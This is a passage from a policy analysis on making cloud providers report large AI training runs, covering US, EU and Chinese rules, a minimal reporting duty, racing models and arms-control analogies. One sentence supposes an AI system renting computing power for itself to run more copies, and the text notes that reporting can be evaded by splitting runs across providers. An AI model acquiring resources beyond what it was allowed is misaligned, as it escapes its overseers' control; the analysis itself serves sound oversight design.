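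State laws in California, New York and Illinois similarly put their duties on developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they manage severe risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The effect of such laws depends heavily on how lawmakers define a frontier model. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would impose unnecessary regulation on relatively harmless models.

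### Other duties on data centers and cloud providers

Several governments already require information from data centers or cloud providers for purposes other than monitoring AI training. Under EU energy law, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy and water use to a European database every year. A regulator could not identify a training run from an annual total, but could use it to help find sites large enough for one. In the UK, the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 require larger cloud providers to register with the data protection regulator and report serious security incidents.

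China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, a term broad enough to include cloud companies, to keep network logs for at least six months and to assist the police and security services. The authorities could use such logs to investigate a training run afterward, but the law sets no compute threshold above which providers must report a run.

Malaysia may go further. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The disclosures would show how much capacity each site had and roughly how heavily it was used. Malaysia has a strong reason to collect them, because BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion of its new rule.

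### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Who reports | About whom | Trigger | What the government receives | Must anyone inspect the workload? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cluster duty; revoked January 2025 | Cluster owner | Itself | 10^20 operations per second | Location and computing power | No |
| Commerce proposal, January 2024; not final when the order was revoked | US cloud provider | Foreign customers | Training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber use | Identity, estimated operations, dates, chips, security | No, but the provider must ask about the run |
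| BIS proposal, September 2024; not final when the order was revoked | Developer or cluster owner | Itself | Run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 per second | Quarterly notice, then answers to questions | No |
| California SB 1047, cluster clause; vetoed September 2024 | Cluster operator, on request | Any customer | Enough computing power to train a covered model | Records of identity, purpose and checks | No, but the operator must assess intent |
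| AI Diffusion Rule; never enforced, repealed November 2026 | Approved data center operator | Itself | Moving chips between countries or building in a new one | Notice 60 days ahead | No |
| Section 744.24; in force since 19 November 2026 | Exporter or data center operator, as license applicant | Companies from restricted countries, and those training for them | Access to more than 12 million TPP | License application; customer checks on request | No, but someone must establish whom a model is for |
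| Monthly reports under the same rule; in force | Exporter | US-owned recipients in five countries | Each shipment of advanced chips | Parties, destination, product, quantity, TPP | No |
| EU AI Act; in force | Developer | Itself | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Notification and technical documentation | The developer already knows |
| California SB 53, in force, and New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer | Itself | Model above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Reports of serious safety incidents | The developer already knows |

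## The case for making cloud providers report large runs

No rule in force requires cloud providers to report a customer's training run to a government simply because the run is large. The most detailed case for involving providers is still the one Egan and Heim made to the US government in October 2023, the month President Biden signed his executive order on AI.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

The scheme would apply to customers who use about as much computation as it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Government and industry would review this threshold regularly. The provider would have to check the customer's registration, directors and board, and identify anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. It would also ask in general terms what the computing power was for, and whether the customer was renting it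 out.

The provider would keep records of whom it had served or turned away, but would report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs could include a place on a sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for much more computing power than the leading models needed at the time. A new unit in the Commerce Department would design the rules with the companies.

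Under this scheme, a well-known American developer could train a very large model without appearing in any report. A duty to report every very large run would go further. The argument for it has six premises:

1. Very large training runs are where new dangerous capabilities are likely to appear.
2. Developers' reports about themselves are not enough.
3. Cloud providers can see such runs at low cost.
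4. The law can confine the duty to a few large customers.
5. Providers will not report enough voluntarily.
6. Governments can use the reports and keep them safe.

The argument needs all six. If developers' own reports were enough, for example, it would not matter how cheaply providers could add theirs.

### 1. Large runs and new capabilities

More training computation steadily reduces a language model's errors in predicting text, but some skills can appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions could hardly add or multiply until scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training computation. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored, since a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers hides gradual progress. The article argues in reply that all-or-nothing results are often the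 ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. If developers cannot predict what their largest models will be able to do, a government has some reason to want advance notice of them.

Critics in the industry doubt that computation is a good measure of danger. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper by the language model developer Cohere, points to growing evidence that more training computation does not necessarily mean more risk. Better algorithms are one reason. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, they have the same effect as doubling the computing budget about every nine months. Over three years that is four doublings, so a result that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24. Improvements made after the main training run can equal another five-fold increase in training computation, and some equal more than a twenty-fold increase.

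Small specialized models can also be dangerous. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug design program, to look for the most toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including some known chemical weapons agents. A threshold meant for frontier language models does not apply to a program like this.

Developers can also shift computation from training to inference by letting a model reason for longer, or running it many times and choosing the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training without such methods may take only 10^24 with them. It finds that existing thresholds all count training and impose no duties on inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that inference already used about four times as much computation as training, and recommends including inference in any measure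 of a model's performance. Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread over several sites than ordinary training, because the chips need to exchange updates less often.

Distillation may be the most serious problem for a threshold, because the developer of the student model does not pay for the teacher's training. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the three US security agencies warned in September 2026 of large-scale distillation from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies doing the distilling had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests, spread over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each new generation of American models they distill.

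But distillation needs a teacher model, and in these cases the teachers were leading models from large developers. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) finds that, in general, once somebody has demonstrated a capability at the frontier, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall and more actors can afford it. A government could therefore learn from a report on a large run that a new capability may be about to appear for the first time, but the report would do little to show who copies it later.

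Reinforcement learning is a smaller problem, because a provider's count of chip-hours includes it. Heavy inference is harder to deal with. The developer with the best trained model can usually also get the most out of extra inference, but a competitor with a smaller model and many chips could catch up without ever carrying out a reportable run.

The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Very large runs are a good place to look first for new general capabilities, though dangerous models can come from elsewhere. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly treats a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. In 2024 the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to the 10^26 threshold, asking "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" (quoted in SecurityWeek). His question is a good argument against banning such models or making developers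 wait for a license, but a duty to report would let developers go ahead.

### 2. What a second report adds

Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on companies to state their own training computation, and none has established an independent technical way to check the figures. They also cannot tell whether a company has disclosed all its relevant runs. Developers have an incentive to understate their totals if a higher figure brings more obligations. The argument for requiring cloud providers to report rests more on this incentive than on known cases of concealment.

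A developer can reasonably object that it knows far more about the run than its provider does. If the law punishes false statements, a less informed report from the provider may seem to add only paperwork and another chance of a leak.

A hypothetical case shows what the second report could add. A developer declares a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below a threshold of 10^26. Its provider reports that the developer used 100,000 H100s for 40 days. At 40 percent of their peak speed, these chips would have done about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The chips may have achieved only 26 percent of their peak speed, about a third of the work may have been tests, or the developer may have left something out. The regulator cannot tell which from the provider's report, but now knows to ask the developer about the difference.

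The provider's report is most valuable when the government has never heard of the developer. If a law relies on developers to report themselves, the government will miss a new company that does not know about the law or ignores it. The provider will still know that somebody has rented tens of thousands of chips. Egan and Heim also consider an AI system that tries to obtain computing power for itself, perhaps to run more copies. There might then be no developer to file a report, but a check that every customer is a genuine legal entity could stop the rental.

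### 3. What providers can see, and at what cost

Egan and Heim expect reporting to cost little because providers already bill by the chip-hour and know how they have connected the chips. They do not think a provider needs access to code, data or any readings from inside the system. But they admit that training and serving a large model both take a lot of computing power, so a provider can't always tell which one a customer is doing.

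Ansari summarizes a study by the research institute RAND that supports this doubt. The study uses game theory to examine how governments might detect AI training, and recommends combining compute-based detection with other approaches such as KYC. KYC checks rely on information about who users are and what they intend, so they can work without a compute threshold. The study also suggests a technical signal, the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. But these operations make up most of the arithmetic in both training and inference, so a high share would be better evidence of AI work in general than of training.

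Workload classification could help draw this distinction, and Ansari rates it as usable now where customers cooperate. Researchers have since tested it against disguised training, but on no more than eight GPUs at a time. A provider required to find every large training run would depend on a method that nobody has publicly tested at that scale.

Legal definitions can make the task even harder. Commerce's 2024 proposal depended on a model's potential for malicious hacking. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* pointed out that providers would need a clearer technical definition, based on something they could measure in advance. Chip-hours would meet that need, at least where the contract specifies them.

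Identity checks are easy for well-known customers but difficult for those trying to hide who they are. *Response to October 17 2023 AC S IFR Request for Public Comment*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, warned that controls on cloud access would depend heavily on the sophistication of providers' know-your-customer (KYC) practices, since Chinese customers might conceal their location or identity. Banks have dealt with this problem for decades and still spend heavily on it. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022.

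Providers can report the hours and chips a customer uses, and the customer's stated purpose, at low cost. Detecting hidden training would cost more and be less reliable. A law that required only these reports would avoid most of the technical objections, but it would depend more on customers telling the truth.

### 4. Few customers, but many data centers without one

The market for very large amounts of computing power has few major buyers and few providers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the $2 trillion in future revenue that customers have committed to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. Haranas (2026), in *AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft Top Gartner's Cloud AI Infrastructure List For 2026*, describes a ranking of 17 providers, from Amazon to smaller specialists such as Lambda and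 Nscale.

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. Universities and most start-ups are far below this. But the number of customers above a fixed threshold will grow as chips get faster and cheaper. Inflation had a similar effect on bank reporting. In 2023 banks still had to report cash transactions above $10,000, a limit set in the early 1970s, so the rule covered many more ordinary payments than it once had. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, while cheaper chips are a reason to raise it. At each review, a government would have to decide again whether it mainly wants to catch a certain level of capability or only the few largest projects.

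A much larger problem is that some of the most important developers do not need a cloud provider. Google, Meta and SpaceX train models in their own data centers, and Ansari notes that controls on cloud access do not reach computing power on a company's own premises at all. A reporting duty limited to rented chips would cover most of Anthropic's work but none of Google's training of its own models. By burdening only the companies that rent, it would give an advantage to those that own data centers and encourage renters to build their own.

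Egan and Heim suggested that the term "compute provider" could include large technology companies that use their own chips, and that these companies could also monitor their own use and keep records. They thought the president would probably have to grant additional authority for this, because the existing order covered only companies that sell computing services.

The law could instead require whoever owns a cluster above a certain size to report the large runs on it, whether the work was a customer's or the owner's. This would treat Google the same as Anthropic's suppliers. It would also suit companies that change roles. Meta, for example, wants to become a "neocloud", a provider that specializes in renting out AI chips, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* (2026). Its duties would stay the same when it moved a cluster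 from its own research to a customer.

When Google reports a run on its own chips, however, the government is again relying on a developer's report about itself. There is no outside provider to confirm the report, so someone else has to check it independently. An auditor could compare the company's records with its chip purchases and electricity bills, though neither would show exactly what the chips did. Under a lease such as Anthropic Direct, the landlord could at least confirm the number of chips and the power supply.

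### 5. Why not leave it to the companies?

Microsoft called for KYC rules before Egan and Heim published their proposal, and seven leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Egan and Heim considered those commitments unenforceable and unlikely to affect the rest of the industry.

Providers also have strong commercial reasons to stay silent. The Decoder reports that a single agreement with Anthropic, worth about $200 billion, makes up more than 40 percent of the future revenue that customers have committed to Google Cloud. A provider that volunteered information about such a large customer could lose that customer to a more discreet competitor. Providers already advertise confidential computing and their respect for privacy. If the law required all providers to report, none could attract customers by promising not to.

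The history of US bank reporting suggests that even a legal duty may achieve little without enforcement. Regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but customers also tried harder to avoid being reported. Tech Policy Press' *Cloud Wars* argues that the exact threshold in Biden's order makes it easier for malicious actors to adjust their behavior and escape detection. A vague threshold would be unfair to honest companies, so it would be better for providers to keep records on customers even when their use is well below the threshold.

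Egan and Heim also warn that if the United States acts alone, customers who value privacy may move to countries with weaker rules, and American providers could lose their lead over time. The 17 companies in Haranas's article include China's Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, and France's OVHcloud. The US government would also lose information about each customer that left. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, stress that a provider can monitor and control how much computing power each customer uses. A government has no such control over chips it has let a company export.

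The threat to leave is less convincing from the largest customers. A developer that needs 100,000 connected chips has few other providers to choose from, often signs contracts years ahead and would lose time by moving. It would probably accept a short confidential report rather than move. A smaller foreign customer that had to hand over its directors' home addresses might well leave, which is a reason to set a high reporting threshold and ask few questions.

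Egan and Heim would also seek agreement with allies, starting with European countries and Japan. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to meet them. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models how penalties affect two separate decisions by a developer: whether to join a scheme and whether to obey its rules. In its model, larger fines deter cheating but can discourage participation, while better detection deters cheating without discouraging participation. If the same holds for a customer choosing between countries, accurate reports with moderate fines would work better than unreliable reports with severe ones.

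### 6. Can governments use the reports and protect them?

A report has little value if nobody acts on it. An authority that receives one could ask the developer for safety test results, check that it protects the model's weights, or compare the provider's figures with the developer's own. Each of these tasks requires people who understand AI training, and Egan and Heim expect a new regulator to know much less than the companies it supervises. They recommend using outside experts, partly to guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

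The workload should be manageable, since a requirement to report the largest runs might produce dozens of reports a year. The US Treasury's financial crimes agency, which receives millions of reports from banks, planned for a budget of $229 million and 350 staff in 2024. A much smaller team could handle the training-run reports, but it would need specialists who can earn far more in industry.

A disadvantage of having few reports is that each would be worth stealing. Rounding the figures and deleting the reports early would limit the damage from a leak, but no government can promise to prevent one.

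The government could also misuse the information. It might use a report collected for safety reasons to pressure a company in an unrelated dispute. According to a SiliconANGLE headline, OpenAI offered the federal government a stake in the company in 2026. If the government accepted such an offer, it would hold confidential reports on the competitors of a company it partly owned.

Civil-liberties critics object to the arrangement itself as well as to particular abuses. Lu warns that a provider with no reason of its own to monitor customers' data may become an agent of the government. Critics can add that once the system exists, the authority might lower the threshold or ask for more detail. Supporters can answer that the provider would pass on only billing facts it already has, about a small number of very large companies. That answer works as long as the law stays within those limits, so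 they should be set in the statute rather than in rules an agency can change by itself.

This premise depends more on the particular government than the other five do. A country could make good use of the reports if it had an independent regulator, money for technical staff, and courts that can enforce limits on how the data is used. Where these are missing, the reports could do more harm than good, even if every provider filed them correctly.

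### Other ways to learn about a large run

A government could choose other methods, alone or in combination. The same questions apply to each:

| Method | Independent of the developer? | Covers data centers that developers own? | What the government learns | When | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by cloud providers | Yes, unless the two are close partners | No | Customer, chips, hours and stated purpose | During the run or soon after | Exposes customers' plans |
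| Reports by developers | No | Yes | Purpose and total computation at all sites | Before the run, if the law requires it | Omissions are hard to notice |
| Registration of clusters | Partly, if chip sellers also report | Yes | Capacity and location | Before any run | Does not show how the owner uses the chips |
| Resident auditors | Yes, if the developer neither chooses nor pays them | Yes | Potentially code, tests and plans | Continuously | Expensive, and gives outsiders access to the most valuable secrets |
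| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Whatever an employee knows, including intentions | Unpredictable | Works only if somebody comes forward |

Registration is the best remedy for the gap left by private data centers. Large clusters are hard to hide because they can use dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and sites have grown since then. The right size limit for registration depends on its purpose. The limit of 16 H100s in the proposed international agreement is meant for close supervision, with a coalition of states led by the United States and China monitoring every larger cluster, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The limit in Biden's order was about 6,000 times higher, equal to about 100,000 H100s.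 A limit much closer to that one would be enough for ordinary domestic reporting.

Resident auditors would work inside the developer's offices, as some US bank examiners do at the largest banks. They could check things that chip-hour records don't show, such as whether the developer ran a safety test before continuing. But Ansari cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level includes short-notice inspections, hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework describes this level as not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Less demanding audits are possible now, though the number of qualified people limits how many developers they could cover.

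Whistleblower protection costs little and can work even where no cloud provider is involved. Egan and Heim, like Rahman, suggest rewarding employees who report violations. Whistleblowers can support a reporting duty but cannot replace it, because employees can report a violation only if there is a rule to break.

If a government could adopt only two of these methods, developer reports and cluster registration would reach more of the leading companies than provider reports would. But provider reports add an independent record for rented chips, and they are one of the few ways to find a large customer that has not reported itself to the government.

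### A minimal duty

A law could keep this advantage and avoid many of the objections by asking providers for very little. One version, with figures chosen for illustration, would work as follows:

1. The duty applies to whoever assigns the chips in a large registered cluster, including a developer that uses its own.
2. The provider checks the identity and ultimate owner of any customer that uses more than 20 million H100-hours in a year, or the equivalent on other chips. That is about 2,300 H100s running all year.
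3. It asks the customer whether any of the work belongs to a training run that will exceed 10^26 FLOP in total, counting all sites and providers.
4. If the customer says yes or refuses to answer, the provider reports its name and owner, the month in which the work began, and the chip-hours rounded to the nearest ten million.
5. If the customer says no, the provider files nothing but keeps the signed answer and the billing records for five years. The authority can ask for them if it gives a specific reason.
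6. A developer with its own cluster answers the same question about itself, and an outside auditor checks its chip-hours.
7. The authority may use the reports only to apply the rules on large training runs, and must review both limits every year.

The provider would not need to run a classifier, look at code or judge how dangerous a model might be. A run of 10^26 FLOP requires 69 million hours, well above the limit of 20 million, so a customer that divided it equally among three providers would still have to answer the question at each one. If the customer used four providers, each share would be about 17 million hours, and none of them would ask the question.

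A customer could also lie, in which case the provider would file no report. The authority would find out only if it had another reason to check the records, such as a tip from an employee or a new model that seemed too capable for the declared computation. Making providers report every customer above 20 million hours would catch more lies, but it would also tell the government about many companies that only serve models to users.

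The reporting duty would miss small biological or chemical models, models distilled from another developer's system, and capabilities that come from heavy inference. It would not cover customers of foreign providers unless those providers' governments adopted similar rules. For a developer with its own data center, the reports would be only as reliable as the auditor. The authority would learn that a very large run was under way and whom to ask about it, but would need other powers to find out whether the resulting model was safe.

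## Whether visibility would calm a race for computing power

Reports on large training runs could slow the present build-up if companies and governments are enlarging their training capacity because they cannot see what their rivals are doing and assume the worst. But companies also add computing power for other reasons. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 mainly to serve paying users, and it would have needed the capacity even if it had known exactly what OpenAI was training.

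### What rivals can already see

A company that falls behind in AI loses customers and investors, while a government that falls behind may fear for its country's security. Congress can also pass a law that binds two American companies, but no legislature can bind both the United States and China.

In both kinds of race, rivals can see part of each other's capacity. Satellite images show new buildings, cooling equipment and substations, and permits show how much power a site may draw. Epoch AI combines such evidence in its public directory of AI data centers. An analyst who counts the cooling units on a roof can estimate how much heat the chips inside could give off, and from that, roughly how many chips there might be. Satellites photograph sites in both Texas and China, though permits are probably easier to obtain in Texas.

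Rivals find it much harder to see how the owner uses the chips. In satellite images, a one-gigawatt site looks much the same whether it is training a new model or answering queries, and rivals often learn of a training run only when the developer announces the model. They would therefore learn a great deal about use from a cloud provider's report, but little new about capacity.

### From fear to restraint

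The argument that visibility calms a race has four steps:

1. Uncertainty leads rivals to overestimate each other.
2. Because of these estimates, they buy more chips and spend less time on safety.
3. Reliable reports correct the estimates.
4. Rivals with accurate estimates slow down, or can agree to do so.

Uncertainty alone makes an estimate less precise, but it leads to overestimates when planners prepare for the worst plausible case. Military planners often do this because being surprised could do them more harm than overspending. A company has to justify idle chips to its investors, so it has more reason to plan for the most likely case. Announcements may mislead it more than a lack of information does. Anthropic's arrangement with Amazon, for example, is for "up to" 5 gigawatts, and a competitor that assumes the full amount will overestimate what Anthropic can train.

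The second step holds only partly for companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a race to the bottom that could make the risks of AI more acute, but he attributes it to commercial incentives. A developer that knows exactly how far ahead it is can still win customers by releasing its next model a month earlier.

Reports calm a race only if rivals have overestimated each other, because a report can also correct an estimate upward. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and wants to match its competitor. If it fears that the competitor has 180,000, it will order 80,000 more, and a report that the true number is 100,000 would make the order unnecessary. But if it believes that the competitor also has 100,000 and a report shows 160,000, it will order 60,000 chips that it would not otherwise have bought.

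Even with accurate estimates, each side may gain by racing. To slow down together, the sides need an agreement and some way to check that the other keeps it. Companies also need to know that antitrust law allows the agreement.

### A model in which information adds to the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analyze a race in which more information can make a disaster more likely. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

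score = capability − safety

If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is low, teams differ little in skill, so skimping on safety can easily decide the race.

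Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by deviating alone. For n teams, the winner's safety depends on what the teams know, up to a maximum of 1:

| What each team knows | Safety level of the winner |
|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | μ / (e × n) |
| Only its own capability, x | x / (e × n − e + 1) |
| Every team's capability | lead over the second team / e |

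For example, when e = 1 in the last formula, a second team that gives up all precautions has a score equal to its capability. The leader can match that score while trading its entire lead for safety, so the larger its lead, the more cautious it can be.

These are the resulting probabilities of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have:

| Enmity e | Importance of skill μ | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
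|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but no law can restore it. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that teams were close to this state, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers have years of results from their own models, so a reporting duty would move them from the fourth column toward the fifth. That change has little effect at high enmity, but at an enmity of 0.5 it reduces the danger when skill matters little and increases it when skill matters a lot.

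### One pair calms down and another speeds up

There are large differences between pairs of rivals that the averages don't show. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, a team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x / 2. When both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead.

| | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Risk of disaster before disclosure | Risk after disclosure |
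|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant rivals | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.45 = 55% | 1 − 0.7 = 30% |
| Close rivals | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.45 = 55% | 1 − 0.1 = 90% |

If the leader cannot see how capable its rival is, it takes the same precautions whether the rival is close or far behind. With disclosure, it takes more precautions when the rival is far behind and drops most of them when the rival is close. At these settings, disclosure reduces the risk whenever the rival has less than half the leader's capability. Averaged over all possible pairs, the two effects cancel exactly, and the risk is 67 percent with or without disclosure.

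The model leaves out much of the race for computing power. Each team's capability is fixed, so a team that learns it is behind cannot buy more chips. All teams also know the true range of capabilities, so none has an exaggerated idea of its rivals. The model therefore cannot show whether reports would dispel false fears, the main benefit their supporters could hope for, and its warning concerns rivals that really are close.

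*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds the same two opposing effects among states racing to use a dangerous military technology. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead does more to improve the chance of winning. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, so the race is as decisive as possible. Competition between AI companies is less decisive, since several can sell similar models.

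Relations between the rivals matter too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state will use a technology before it has learned to control the risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. A capable laggard with a bitter enemy has less reason to wait, so telling it that it has fallen behind could be dangerous even if the gap is wide.

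The leading American AI companies resemble the close pair. In November 2026 Amodei described them as "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. They already know this because they can test each other's released models. A report on a training run would add early news of a rival's next model, which would give each company a reason to bring its own release forward. Computation is only part of capability, however, so a rival would learn less from chip-hours than the theoretical model assumes.

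### When transparency exposes a state

Governments also worry about what else a rival could do with the information. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) conclude that states seldom agree to limit arms, even when both would save money, mainly because of the difficulty of monitoring. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens the security of the state being monitored, and for some weapons no level of monitoring does both. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of Vaynman's work on new technology, notes that monitoring data might reveal, for example, other military capabilities or targets.

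A register of large AI clusters has this problem even if it contains no code, data or weights. The locations would help an attacker plan sabotage, and the number and type of chips would show where tighter export controls would hurt most. China has some reason to expect the register to be used for export controls, because the US export rule of November 2026 already relies on customer checks to deny Chinese companies access to chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed that rule. Amodei also supports stricter export controls, including a bill to track Nvidia chips sold abroad more closely.

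Chips that serve both civilian and military purposes make the tradeoff harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how such technologies affect the prospects for arms control. Military use can be hard to tell from civilian use, and inspectors may see valuable civilian secrets. AI data centers have both problems. The same cluster could train a chatbot and then a military model, while also running work for hundreds of private customers. Monitoring that never reads content protects those customers better, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish the chatbot from the military model.

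### The missile gap and the limits of counting

The best-known case of an exaggerated threat is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American politicians and some intelligence officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in building long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. In June 1961, an American intelligence estimate still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. By September, better satellite photographs had led analysts to lower the estimate to 10 to 25.

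The photographs corrected the error but did not end the build-up, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced how strong the American position was, and a year later the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. Some historians think it did so partly because the information that reassured Washington had exposed Soviet weakness.

Satellites can count missile launchers without the other side's help, but not chips inside a building. Missiles also earn no money, so once the US government knew it was ahead, it could in principle have saved the cost of building more. A company that learned it was ahead in computing power could still profit from buying more.

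The arms treaties that followed show how countries can keep competing when an agreement limits only what each side can see. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missile launchers, which their satellites could count. They did not limit warheads, and both later put several warheads on many of their missiles. A treaty that capped the electricity supply of data centers could have a similar result, because each side could move its chips from serving customers to training.

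Later treaties allowed on-site inspections. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, gave each side up to 18 a year. At missile bases, inspectors could count the warheads on a selected missile while covers hid their design. This is probably the closest precedent for monitoring that checks a quantity without revealing the content. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits the treaty and others like it with making East-West competition more stable and predictable. But inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency arrangements in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

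Warheads are also much easier to keep track of than computation. Removing a warhead from a missile takes time and equipment, and a false count can still be discovered at the next inspection. An operator can switch a cluster to an undeclared job within minutes and switch it back before an inspector arrives. Inspectors would have to back up occasional visits with continuous measurements, such as power meter readings.

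### Who receives the reports

A report can calm only those who see it. If Amazon reports a run by Anthropic to the US government and the government keeps the report secret, the government might become less worried about its own companies, but OpenAI and China would learn nothing from the report and have no new reason to slow down.

Instead of passing on the report, the government could tell all leading developers something more limited, such as whether any company had started a training run above an agreed size, without naming the company or the number of chips. With so few companies, developers might guess which one it was. But if nobody had started such a run, saying so could reassure close rivals without revealing anyone's capability or how close they were.

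Between governments, even a complete report is only one side's claim about itself. A state that receives the other's figures needs to check them, and Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for this purpose:

- Layer 1 is on the chip. Security features built into the hardware produce signed evidence about the work it does.
- Layers 2 and 3 are devices outside the chip, namely taps on the network and sensors that measure physical signals such as power draw.
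- Layers 4 to 6 rely on people who know what is happening in the data centers and laboratories. Whistleblower programs are the example that Baker and colleagues work out in most detail.

The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. Suppose each had an even chance of missing a violation. If their failures were unrelated, the chance that all six missed it would be

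(1/2)^6 ≈ 1.6 percent

However, a government that silenced its employees could defeat all three personnel layers at once, which would raise the chance to 12.5 percent. This matters most for authoritarian states, where whistleblowers face the greatest risks. The technical layers are still mostly unproven at the scale of a whole data center.

Verification between states therefore requires much more than a duty on cloud providers. Inspectors could still find a provider's records a useful starting point to compare with the readings. But a foreign government would be unlikely to accept the records alone, since the provider operates under the other government's laws.

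### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asked the industry to improve AI models more slowly so that work on risks could keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate. He published a second part on 30 November. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for common standards so that companies would not lose ground by taking more time over safety. OpenAI had paused much of its training in September and said that this put it at a competitive disadvantage.

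Voluntary delays like these are a good test of what provider reports could do. OpenAI cannot check Anthropic's delay itself, but Amazon or Google could see whether a job using tens of thousands of connected chips began on its machines in December. Even the minimal report described earlier gives the starting month, which would be enough to tell a November start from a January one. The evidence would be less clear if Anthropic divided the run among its suppliers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, so its chips will be busy in any case.

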